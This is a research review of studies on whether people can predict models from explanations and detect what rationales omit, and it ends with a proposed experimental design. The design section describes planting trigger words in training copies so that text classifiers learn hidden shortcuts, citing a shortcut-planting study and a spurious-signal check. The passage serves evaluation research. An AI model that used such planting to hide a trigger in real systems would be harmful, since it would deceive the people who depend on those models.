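Explanations raised language models' accuracy far more than people's, but mostly because the models answered more questions. Hong and Roth had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1 make the same kind of prediction as the human participants. With explanations, accuracy rose by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mainly because it guessed on 91.4% of the questions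 instead of 56.6%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

The choice of follow-up questions also made a large difference. GPT-4's chains of thought raised the stronger model's accuracy by 23.4 points on scalar adjustments but by only 1.0 point on contextualized questions, where it was already right 82.2% of the time without them. An experimenter could therefore make the same explanations look very useful or nearly useless. Hong and Roth conclude that the questions are part of the evaluation and that their design is not neutral.

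The participants' comments include a case in which an omission caused difficulty. GPT-4 used the phrase "if all conditions align" to explain whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. The follow-up question changed a condition, and the participant could not tell whether the answer would change too. In another case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and gave a wrong prediction after having predicted correctly without the explanation. People tended to do well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question.

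### Longer explanations and better predictions

If fuller explanations help people understand a model, adding influential features to an explanation should improve their predictions of the model's output. Hong and Roth tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), though only with language models as the predictors. Three models of seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The main predictor, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The second question is a "counterfactual" in a looser sense than a one-word edit, because it could ask about something else entirely.

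Some explanations came from an attribution method applied to the passage. A template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the one, two or three most influential sentences. The table gives the gain over predictions without an explanation, in percentage points of exactly matching answers:

| Model | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
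|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 | 14.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Average | 13.8 | 14.2 | 16.9 |

Three sentences were better than one for every model, but two were worse than one for Llama and Qwen, and most of the average improvement came from Mistral. Individual influential words hardly helped, no matter how many the explanation listed. Adding the most influential word to an explanation that already contained the most influential sentence lowered the average gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points. When DeepSeek-R1 was the predictor instead of GPT-5-mini, the versions with and without the word worked equally well for Llama, so the drop may be specific to GPT-5-mini.

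A more serious problem is that the extra sentences may have supplied answers. The prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5-mini the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so each additional sentence was new text that could answer the second question directly. Hong and Roth also tried inserting a random sentence. For Llama, this gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered. But they tested this only for explanations with a single sentence, so the result can't show how much of the further gain from two or three sentences came from having more of the passage.

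They also trained a small language model on the explanations and tested it with the passage included in its input. Training on the single-sentence explanations changed its accuracy by −1.0 to +0.2 points. This test differed in that the small model was trained on explanations beforehand instead of being given one when it answered. Still, the result fits the suspicion that the sentences helped GPT-5-mini mostly because they came from a passage it was not given.

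Self-generated explanations gave mixed results. Chains of thought produced the largest gains, between 18.4 and 24.0 points, while justifications written after the answer added only 2.8 to 4.5. Length doesn't explain this advantage, because the chains of thought were only slightly longer than the single-sentence explanations for Qwen and shorter for the other two models. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent prose with a language model reduced the gains to between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

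### When an incomplete rationale leads to good predictions

People can predict a model well from a rationale that leaves out important factors. The rationale may reveal the answer, people may already know the task, or the test items may not involve any of the omitted factors.

Answer leakage is easiest to see when participants predict the very output that the rationale explains. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, examined measures of this kind, which compare how accurately a person or program predicts the model's label from the input *x* with and without the rationale *r*:

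simulatability gain = accuracy(x, r) − accuracy(x)

Chan and colleagues reason that the best possible rationale on such a measure is the predicted label itself. For the restaurant review, the word "positive" would let everyone predict the label, but its completeness would be zero. They use this as a check on the measures, which are meant to capture whether a rationale agrees with a label. They also acknowledge that a rationale with the highest score may not explain all of the model's reasoning.

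Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing other inputs, but that is not always enough. In one of Hong and Roth's examples from the June comparison, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought for the first question said that the passage "does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine". Before reading this, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. That prediction required no information about how the model used the passage. Experimenters can find such items by checking whether the rationale states or directly implies the answer to the test question.

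Knowing the task can help people predict the model's output even if the rationale tells them nothing about the model. Most people would correctly predict that the restaurant classifier labels a review about small portions and slow service as negative. Experimenters can use a control without explanations to measure this baseline accuracy and subtract it. In Hase and Bansal's study, the baseline was 63% to 71%.

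The control does not remove knowledge of the task that the rationale provides. To estimate how much of the gain came from such knowledge, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Each model's own chain of thought helped most in predicting that model, but those of the other two were only 0.4 to 5.0 points behind. Llama's own chain of thought raised accuracy in predicting Llama by 24.0 points, while Qwen's raised it by 22.8. Qwen's chain of thought can hardly be a complete account of how Llama reached its answers, so most of the gain must have come from information about the passage and the questions. A study with people could use the same comparison to separate the information a rationale gives about the task from the information it gives about the model.

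Neither control helps if none of the test items vary the omitted factor. Hase and Bansal generated their edits automatically, and their procedure did not require an edit to every factor that had influenced the prediction. The January study may have made the problem worse by prompting language models to write follow-up questions whose answers they could "confidently guess" from the tested model's first answer. Questions about a hidden influence would rarely meet that requirement. The restaurant test can detect the omission of "Friday" only if some of the edits change the day.

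Even then, the overall average can hide the effect. Suppose one item in twenty changes the day, and mentioning Friday raises accuracy on those items from 30% to 80%. Overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points, about as much as it did in the January study. Experimenters should therefore report accuracy separately for items that change each factor. They also need some edits that change the day without changing the label, as in the long review. Otherwise, participants could succeed by assuming that changing the day always changes the label.

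### When a complete rationale leads to poor predictions

People can also fail to predict the model from a complete rationale. Suppose the rationale for the short review is "The review contains 'generous' and 'Friday', which count in its favour, and 'slow', which counts against it." It mentions all three weighted words, but a reader still can't work out what the model would predict if "Friday" became "Tuesday", because the rationale gives neither the weights nor the constant of −1. A reader might reasonably assume that "generous" and "slow" cancel out and predict either label.

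Adding the weights would make the rationale longer and require some arithmetic. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants also struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples when they later made predictions. Scores in their forward test therefore depend partly on memory, whereas the counterfactual test keeps the explanation next to the item.

The choice of items can help separate these difficulties from an omission. If people do badly only on edits to factors that the rationale leaves out, the omission is the likely cause. If they do equally badly on edits to factors that it mentions, they probably can't apply it, and the test provides little evidence about its completeness. The mentioned factors have to include some that people would not guess. People could predict the effect of smaller portions without using the rationale, but few would predict the effect of changing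 the day unless they had read about it.

This test also needs a control group that sees no rationale, because wrong predictions are evidence of an omission only if the comparison rules out the ordinary difficulty of the item. Suppose half of the participants correctly predict the effect of changing "Friday" to "Tuesday" after reading the rationale with all three words. If only one in ten does so without a rationale, mentioning Friday has helped a great deal. If people do worse with a rationale about portions than with none, the rationale may have led them to think that nothing else matters.

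### Trying out a study on simulated participants

An experimenter can check in advance whether an explanation contains enough information for the task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe one such check, SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. For each version of the material that participants might receive, they train a separate machine-learning model, called an agent, on examples with correct answers and then test it. If the agent does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably isn't worth testing on people.

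In one experiment, Chen and colleagues asked agents and people to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. After 16 training examples, agents were right 94.5% of the time with LIME explanations, 52.5% with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and 55.6% with no explanation. The researchers then recruited 20 people online for each condition and gave them 15 training examples. People were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation. The agents had correctly singled out LIME as the most helpful, but their accuracy with it was 25 points higher than people's. That gap is a rough measure of how far people fall short of what an explanation makes possible.

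Agents can also help researchers decide how much material to show people. In another experiment, agents had to tell whether a model had been trained on data with a particular error. They were right 63.2% of the time when they saw SHAP explanations for one data point, 84% with ten points and 99.8% with 100. Chen and colleagues therefore gave people charts that summarised 1,000 points, since a handful would not have contained enough information to find the error.

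The agents' forward test was less strict than Hase and Bansal's, because each agent saw the explanation for the same input whose output it had to predict. With LIME, an agent could learn to approximate that output by adding up the displayed weights, which may largely explain its 99.8% accuracy after 32 examples. Chen and colleagues compare the agents with Hase and Bansal's participants, whose accuracy was also highest with LIME. However, the human figures combine forward tests, where the explanations were for other inputs, with counterfactual tests, where they were for the unedited versions of the inputs.

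To study completeness, experimenters could train agents on restaurant reviews with and without the website's rationales, then test them on edits that change the day. The number of training examples would have to be small, because an agent that saw enough labelled reviews would learn the weight of "Friday" from them and need no rationale. Agents also can't reveal a factor that the experimenters have overlooked. Finding one may require participants who can try their own edits.

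## Studies in which people question, edit and use the model

In an interactive evaluation, participants choose what to ask the model or what to change in its input, then see how the model responds. A probe is one such question or edit.

A fixed test reveals an omission only if its items vary the missing factor. With probes, participants can vary factors that the experimenters never thought of. In the short restaurant review with the rationale "The portions were generous", for example, a participant who wonders whether the day matters can change it. Different people will try different edits, so their pooled results cover more factors. If each participant had a one in ten chance of changing the day, the chance that at least one of twenty would do so is 88%.

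Participants may also test only the words that the rationale mentions. The obvious check here is to delete "generous". This makes the label negative, which shows that the word mattered, and many people would stop there. To find an omission, they have to change words that the rationale doesn't mention, and there are usually far more of those.

### Varying how much an explanation includes

Few researchers have deliberately varied completeness. Kulesza and colleagues did so with their music recommender, although their participants could only read and reread paper sheets, not query the program. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Each named five artists and then listened to up to eight songs the program had picked. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it.

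The sheets differed between four groups:

| Group | People | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty shown | Overview of the whole process | Explanation of the song choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | 15 | yes | yes | trees from the real procedure |
| Medium on both | 5 | 10 | yes | no | one tree that imitates it |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | 5 | no | no | trees from the real procedure |
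| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | 15 | yes | yes | one test that imitates it |

Completeness here means how many kinds of information the sheets contained and how many listeners they listed. Even in the most complete version, the sheet about the song choice showed only four of the 100 trees.

To measure understanding, Kulesza and colleagues counted each participant's correct statements about the program, subtracted the incorrect ones and scaled the result from 0 to 10. The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the four best scores, with a maximum of 8.4. The group with high soundness and low completeness saw the same kind of song sheet, but its scores were among the worst. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

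That conclusion depends on very few people. The two groups with high soundness, which give the cleanest comparison, had eight members in total, and the researchers ran no significance tests because they designed the study to be qualitative. The scoring also favoured the fuller sheets, because participants got credit for correctly describing how the program chose artists, and the overview told them how. The certainty figures, which also counted as extra completeness, seem to have had no effect, since only two participants mentioned them. The study is decent evidence that people understand a system better when told how it works, but it provides little evidence about rationales for single predictions, where the missing item might be one word out of eleven.

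Participants responded well to long explanations, which the researchers had expected to put them off. The researchers asked participants whether learning about the program had been worth the effort, and subtracted their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from the answer. The low-soundness, high-completeness group had the best result, more than three times as favourable as that of the medium group or the low-completeness group. It also trusted its explanations least. Some members noticed that the sheets kept citing a single feature, such as loudness, and found this hard to believe.

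The most useful results for a study of omissions are participants' final ratings of whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information. The researchers expected the low-completeness group to rate its explanations as more accurate than complete, and the low-soundness group to do the reverse. The two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, and both groups rated their explanations as slightly more accurate than complete. The low-soundness group had the fullest set of sheets but wrongly rated them as incomplete.

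People also suspected omissions where there were none. Every group received a full list of the song features that the program could use, yet every participant assumed at some point that the program used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the program had access to the lyrics. The researcher refused to answer, so she read the list again and decided that it probably didn't have access.

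### Editing reviews to lower a classifier's confidence

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), participants could test such suspicions on the model. Two models, a logistic regression and Google's neural language model BERT, classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, each with almost 90% accuracy. People are right about 60% of the time, little better than chance, so participants had few useful beliefs of their own to rely on.

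The researchers recruited 173 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and assigned them to seven groups of about 25. Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, participants:

1. guessed whether the model had called it genuine or fake;
2. saw the model's prediction and its confidence;
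3. edited the review for up to three minutes to lower that confidence, while the screen showed the effect of each edit.

During training, most groups also saw an explanation that highlighted words in the review, and the highlights changed as participants edited the text. The test reviews had no highlights, but participants could still watch the model's confidence.

The rules prohibited edits that changed the guest's experience, such as adding that the staff were unfriendly, but allowed edits such as changing "My husband and I" to "We". A rule like this suits the search for spurious correlations. In the restaurant review, it would prohibit changing the text to say the service was prompt but would allow changing the day of the week.

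The table gives the results for each group. The confidence figures are average reductions, in percentage points, on the test reviews. The last column is the share of test reviews whose label participants managed to change.

| Model | Explanation during training | Predictions guessed correctly | Confidence reduced | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
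| Logistic regression | its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | the same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly helped people guess the predictions, not even the logistic regression's word weights, which are a complete and accurate account of how that model works. People who had seen the weights guessed correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. One reason may be that a review contains too many weighted words to add up by eye. The accuracy figures also include guesses about the earliest reviews, before participants had learned anything, which would hide some of the improvement.

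Editing gave clearer results. Participants lowered the logistic regression's confidence by 21.3 points when they could see the word weights and by 8.0 when they could not. This advantage shrank to 3 points on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues call that difference statistically significant, but their reported interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

The explanations that helped people most with BERT came from a second model, a logistic regression that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. The researchers highlighted words according to the logistic regression's weights and, for one group, added a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. On the test reviews, the group with the list lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (interval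 8.7 to 19.9). The group with highlighting alone lowered it by 5.0 points more than the group without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Around a fifth of the insertions and deletions involved words from the list.

This is mildly encouraging for metrics such as RACE, which also take their words from a logistic regression, because the words on the list evidently did influence BERT. However, the imitator was trained on BERT's predictions, whereas Patil's reference model is not trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

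Participants without explanations could also probe the model as much as they liked. People made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so they saw the model's response to about 225 different texts. Those without explanations still guessed correctly between 53% and 57% of the time. Unlimited access to a model doesn't guarantee that people work out what it relies on, at least when it relies on many weak cues. A single strong cue such as "Friday" should be easier to find.

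Highlights may also affect which words people edit. The most strongly highlighted 20% of words received 32% to 49% of the edits, depending on the type of edit and explanation. People may have favoured some of those words anyway, because they change nouns and adjectives more readily than words like "the". But if highlights do attract edits, an incomplete extractive rationale will draw attention away from the words it omits. Someone who sees "superb" and "generous" highlighted will probably try those words first and may run out of time before trying "Friday".

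For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that a rationale is complete. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" and "generous" with "large" in the long review keeps the customer's opinion the same but changes the model's prediction to negative. A participant can make this edit without learning that the day affects the prediction.

### Asking for more explanations

Instead of editing the text, people can ask for further explanations until they have seen enough. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name that lets them do this in a typed conversation. A user might ask which words mattered most, what would change the prediction or which training examples are similar. One program works out which type of explanation the user wants, and others generate it. The system covers three classifiers. One answers yes-or-no questions about a passage,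 another detects offensive tweets, and the third sorts lines of dialogue into types such as questions and requests.

Ten students who worked at the researchers' institute tried the system and rated its answers. They found free-text rationales helpful 62.5% of the time, lists of important words 42.3% and counterfactuals 27.0%. Counterfactuals scored lowest partly because the program that generated them often failed to find a change that altered the label.

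Six people then took a prediction test. Four were authors of the paper and two came from the first group. Each received nine texts without the classifier's prediction. Each text came with six types of explanation, shown one at a time in random order. After each explanation, the participant could guess the prediction or ask for the next explanation. Participants chose when to stop but not what to ask, so this test is less interactive than the system itself.

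| Explanation | Correct guesses when participants had seen it | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 94.7% | 68.4% |
| Important words | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| Important sentences | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Similar examples | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Counterfactual | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial example (a small change meant to fool the model) | 84.0% | 56.0% |

The order of the rows means very little. The percentages fit 18 correct guesses out of 19 for free-text rationales and 32 out of 35 for important words, so one more wrong guess would have moved the rationales down to third place. The rows also don't isolate each explanation's effect, because people looked at about four explanations before they guessed, and the guess counted towards all of them.

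Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predict a model more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. The study can't establish this because no group received only one explanation. People who can freely ask for another explanation will often do so, whether or not they need it. How much the explanations helped is also unclear, because nobody predicted the model's answers without them. The classifier for yes-or-no questions was right 72% of the time and the one for tweets 81%, so a participant who knew the right answers would have matched the classifiers fairly often without any explanation.

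The success of the free-text rationales may be another case of answer leakage. A separate language model wrote them. In the basic version, this model was given the classifier's prediction but no information about how the classifier reached it, so it could easily hint at the label but could only guess at the real factors.

Feldhus and colleagues sensibly suggest that people use rationales and lists of important words to form a hypothesis about the model, then use counterfactuals to check it. A restaurant owner could first read in the rationale that the portions mattered and then ask what else would have changed the label. If the answer involved the day of the week, the owner would see that the rationale had left it out. But the counterfactual program would have to produce that change, and InterroLang's often produced nothing.

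### Chatbots that explain a model

Since then, researchers have used large language models to run the conversation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a model's advice with explanations and could change their decision. Some could open the explanations from a dashboard, and others got them through a conversation, which in one version ran on a language model. One tool let people change the applicant's details and see the new prediction, so they could have looked for influences the other explanations missed.

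He and colleagues instead measured understanding, trust and reliance. People who used the conversational interface understood the model somewhat better and trusted it more than those with the dashboard. But both groups followed its advice too often, and the language model made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. If so, a fluent chatbot could be a poor tool for a completeness study, because participants who think they already understand the model have no reason to keep probing.

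The most relevant recent study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026), tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. It began with interviews of nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature-importance chart showing how much each detail had raised or lowered it, a set of curves showing how it would change if one detail changed, and a counterfactual showing the smallest changes that would improve it. For each explanation, they had to answer four questions, some of which could not be answered from that explanation.

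Participants read the charts correctly, but when the charts didn't answer a question, they rarely said so and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions. For example, all nine took the shape of the curves as a sign of how important each detail had been. A steep curve only means that the score would change a lot if the detail changed. How much the applicant's present value contributed can't be reliably inferred from it.

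Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When all three explanations were on the screen, many interviewees stuck with the one they liked best. One interviewee had inferred the ranking of the details from the curves and treated the feature-importance chart as confirmation, although only the chart contained a ranking. A chatbot that answered questions with the right kind of explanation did not correct many of the mistaken beliefs, because it never told people what was wrong with their first inference.

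Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question. A language model interprets the question and checks it against a prepared description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the question goes beyond that, the chatbot explains why and offers a different explanation. The figures in each explanation come from programs run on the credit model, not from the language model.

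They tested it online with 316 people. Each participant saw either feature-importance charts or curves, first for two sample applicants and then for two new ones. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each sample applicant. Nobody had a chatbot during the test, which consisted of ten questions. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right:

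| Condition | Feature-importance chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits and offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large effects, with more than 50 people in each cell. The full chatbot also improved accuracy on the four questions where "cannot tell" was the wrong answer (from 67.6% to 80.4% for the feature-importance chart, and by 13.4 points for the curves), so the effects don't just reflect a greater readiness to give that answer. However, the test questions were designed to catch the same mistakes that the chatbot's descriptions included, which had come up in the interviews. The online study also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that one wouldn't work as well comes only from the nine interviews.

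The participants' ratings help to explain why people are poor judges of completeness. People who had used the chatbot that only explained the limits gave the feature-importance chart a lower rating for being "sufficiently detailed" than people who saw the same type of chart without a chatbot. The chatbot users had presumably learned what the chart left out. Ratings of the curves did not differ in this way.

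These participants learned to notice when a kind of information was missing, such as the effect of a higher income when the chart shows only the effect of the current one. A missing factor is harder to notice. Someone can know that a rationale for a restaurant review doesn't give the weights of the words without knowing that "Friday" should have been on the list.

### Whether anyone measured detection

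The studies of chatbots, edits and dialogues did not measure whether participants detected omissions. A participant can understand a model better, manipulate it, predict its output or enjoy using it without noticing that a particular rationale left something out. To measure detection, experimenters need to use an explanation with a known omission and record whether participants find it.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check ten worked solutions each to school mathematics problems. Most of the solutions in their collection contained a planted error of one of nine types, including a missing step. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the faulty step.

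Some participants read the solution as plain text. The others used buttons to move through one of three interactive versions, which showed it as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram. People detected 73.5% of the errors in plain text, compared with 80.6%, 82.5% and 85.6% in the interactive versions. They were also slightly faster with the interactive versions, taking 58 to 60 seconds per question instead of 65. Those versions also added colour coding and a summary of the problem, so the improvement may come more from the layout than from the interaction.

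These figures combine all the error types, most of which involve a false statement rather than an omission. A missing step in mathematics also differs from an omission in a rationale. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom in square feet, given the number of six-inch tiles along each side. If the solution never converted inches to feet, anyone could discover this by working through the problem. Studying the restaurant review would not reveal that "Friday" is missing from the rationale, because the evidence is in the classifier. Zhou and colleagues' participants could not query a model and did not need to.

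Kulesza and colleagues also knew which of their explanations were incomplete, and they asked participants to judge completeness. But participants could consult only the sheets, and they rated completeness hardly differently from accuracy. Arora and colleagues gave people a way to find omissions but didn't ask them to look for any. None of the six studies gave participants a rationale that omitted a factor known to have influenced the prediction, let them probe the model, and scored whether they found that factor.

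## A design for an interactive completeness study

The proposed study would measure whether people can detect omissions in a rationale by probing the model. It would use short reviews and small classifiers so that the experimenters can test every word and know what a complete rationale would contain.

### Declaring the factors

Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters publish the list of factors for each review, the test they used and the smallest effect that counts. Otherwise they could decide afterwards that a word most participants missed was too weak to matter. The proposed test is to replace a word with a neutral one of the same kind, such as "Friday" with "Tuesday", because deleting a word can leave a sentence that no customer would write. A word goes on the list if replacing it changes the probability by at least 0.10.

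A single cut-off can lead to disputes over words just below it. In the long restaurant review, "slow" changes the probability by only 0.05. A participant who reported it as missing would be marked wrong, even though the word does affect the classifier. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would this change your answer?*, a study of language models. They counted an edit to a prompt as changing a behaviour if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. They excluded edits with effects in between.

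For the reviews, the lower limit could be 0.02, and the experimenters would discard any review containing a word with an effect between 0.02 and 0.10. That rules out the long restaurant review. The short one, "Generous portions on Friday, though service was slow", can stay because "Generous" changes the probability by 0.24, "Friday" by 0.35 and "slow" by 0.20, and the other five words have no effect.

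### Planting factors and confirming their effects

Experimenters can deliberately make a text classifier rely on particular words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe a method in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They copied examples from a dataset, inserted special words into the copies and labelled each copy according to those words, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. Classifiers trained on the combined data learned to rely on the inserted words.

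Bastings and colleagues confirmed this with a test set in which only the inserted words indicated the label. The classifiers trained on the mixture were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers of the same type trained without the insertions were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, training on the mixture lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

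A completeness study would have to plant ordinary words, such as weekdays, months or street names, because any participant would notice artificial ones like the "#0" that Bastings and colleagues inserted. The planted words would also have to predict the label less reliably, because if one word determines every label, a rationale has only one factor to include. For example, experimenters could label the copies according to the planted word only 80% of the time, so that other factors could also influence the prediction.

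The experimenters then have to check that the finished classifier uses what they planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images that the classifier had placed outside the category a signal was meant to indicate, added the signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and counted how many images then moved into that category. They called a classifier spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and category. The same check would work with "on Friday" inserted into a few hundred reviews.

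Planting a factor doesn't remove the others, and a neural classifier may also use words the experimenters never considered. If it does, a supposedly complete rationale has a real omission, and a participant who finds it loses a point. The experimenters should therefore test every word and every pair of words in each review. An eight-word review needs 36 tests and a 20-word review needs 210, which are easy to run on a small classifier.

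As a further check, the experimenters would remove everything that is not on the list and see whether the probability stays the same. This follows Luo and Abulnaga (2026), who, in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, try to reduce hidden influences on a language model by removing from the question whatever the model's explanation does not credit, then asking again. The check can't replace the tests of single words and pairs, because words with opposite effects can cancel out, as "generous" and "slow" do in the long review.

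Each participant should also get a different classifier, with different planted words, on every trial. Otherwise, someone who discovers "Friday" once would look for it in every later review. In one task, Chen and colleagues similarly let each example come from a different dataset and model so that their simulated participants couldn't memorise one model's behaviour.

### Writing the rationales

The experimenters write four rationales for each review. Two mention every listed factor and two leave one out, and each kind comes in the review's own words and in a paraphrase. For the short review, they could be:

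| Wording | Complete | "Friday" omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The generous portions and the Friday visit counted in favour, and the slow service counted against. | The generous portions counted in favour of a positive label, and the slow service counted against. |
| Paraphrased | The large helpings and the end-of-week visit counted in favour, and the long wait counted against. | The large helpings counted in favour of a positive label, and the long wait counted against. |

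All four have 16 words. If omissions made rationales shorter, participants could learn to call the short ones incomplete without thinking about the classifier.

Length also affects how people respond to an explanation. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (2026) tested how GPT-4's explanations affected 124 people's judgements of the political leaning of news articles. The odds of a changed decision were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones.

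Irrelevant detail may hide an omission. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Every explanation was accurate, but some added accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. Among the 28 people who saw the least detail, eight indicated that important information was missing, and fewer did in each of the other two groups. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. The filler in the table above ("of a positive label") is therefore as dull as possible.

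The study paraphrases the factors so that a person should still recognise them but a program that matches words would find nothing. The experimenters need to check in a pilot that people do recognise them, by asking which part of the review each phrase refers to. "End-of-week visit" might fail because some readers would take it to mean Saturday.

The study should also vary which factor the rationale omits. If a rationale leaves out "generous", a reader can compare it with the review and suspect the omission without any probing, because portions are an obvious reason to like a restaurant. A reader would find it much harder to suspect that "Friday" was left out. Including both kinds of omission would show how much of people's success at detecting them comes from knowing about restaurants.

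A study can also keep the text exactly the same and change the classifier. Suppose a twin classifier gives "Friday" no weight, starts from a constant of 0.5 instead of −1, and keeps the original effects of "generous" and "slow". It still gives the short review a probability of 0.62. The rationale that omits "Friday" is incomplete for the original classifier but complete for the twin. Someone who only reads would see identical screens in both cases, so they could not judge completeness better than chance. If readers did do better over many such pairs, something else in the study must be revealing the answer.

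### Probing or only reading

The experimenters randomly assign each participant to one of two groups. Both groups see the same reviews, predictions and rationales. One group can make eight edits to each review and see the new probability after each edit. The other group can only read, but spends about the same amount of time. Participants should stay in one group throughout, because someone who has discovered omissions by editing reviews would read later rationales differently.

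Readers also answer every question twice, although they learn nothing new in between, so that the study can measure any benefit from a second look alone. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from growing familiarity with the texts.

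Eight edits is close to the average of 7.5 per review that participants in the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues made when they were free to choose. The short restaurant review has only five words likely to carry information ("generous", "portions", "Friday", "service" and "slow"), so eight edits allow one for each, with three left for combinations or second attempts. Fewer might not be enough, because people start with what the explanation shows them. In the same study, people made between 43% and 67% of their first deletions and substitutions on the most strongly highlighted 20% of words. Everyone should have to use all eight edits, because people who stopped early would have less chance to find an omission, and the study would partly measure persistence.

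If the budget allows, a third group could watch a recording of another participant's edits and results. Comparing this group with participants who made their own edits would show whether choosing the edits matters or seeing the results is enough.

### What participants answer

The instructions have to explain what a missing factor is. In one of the studies in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), nine participants thought ChatGPT's answers showed, at least to some extent, how the system had reached them. People who assume this may not realise that a rationale can leave anything out. Participants would answer yes or no to the question "Did anything in the review noticeably change the prediction without being mentioned in the rationale?" and give their confidence from 50% to 100%, once before the edits (or the extra reading time) and once after.

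Participants who say that the explanation is missing something are then asked to name it, because they could have answered correctly through a lucky guess or a wrong idea, and only what they name can show whether they found the real omission. In the study by Correll and colleagues, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least detail noticed a problem with race or gender. But across all three groups, only three people partly identified the information that drove the model's predictions, and nobody identified it fully.

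People should score these names because language models can be poor at related tasks, even when their overall accuracy looks acceptable. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to look for acknowledged hints. Its judgments matched people's 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Two people who don't know which group a participant was in could score the names, with a third to settle disagreements.

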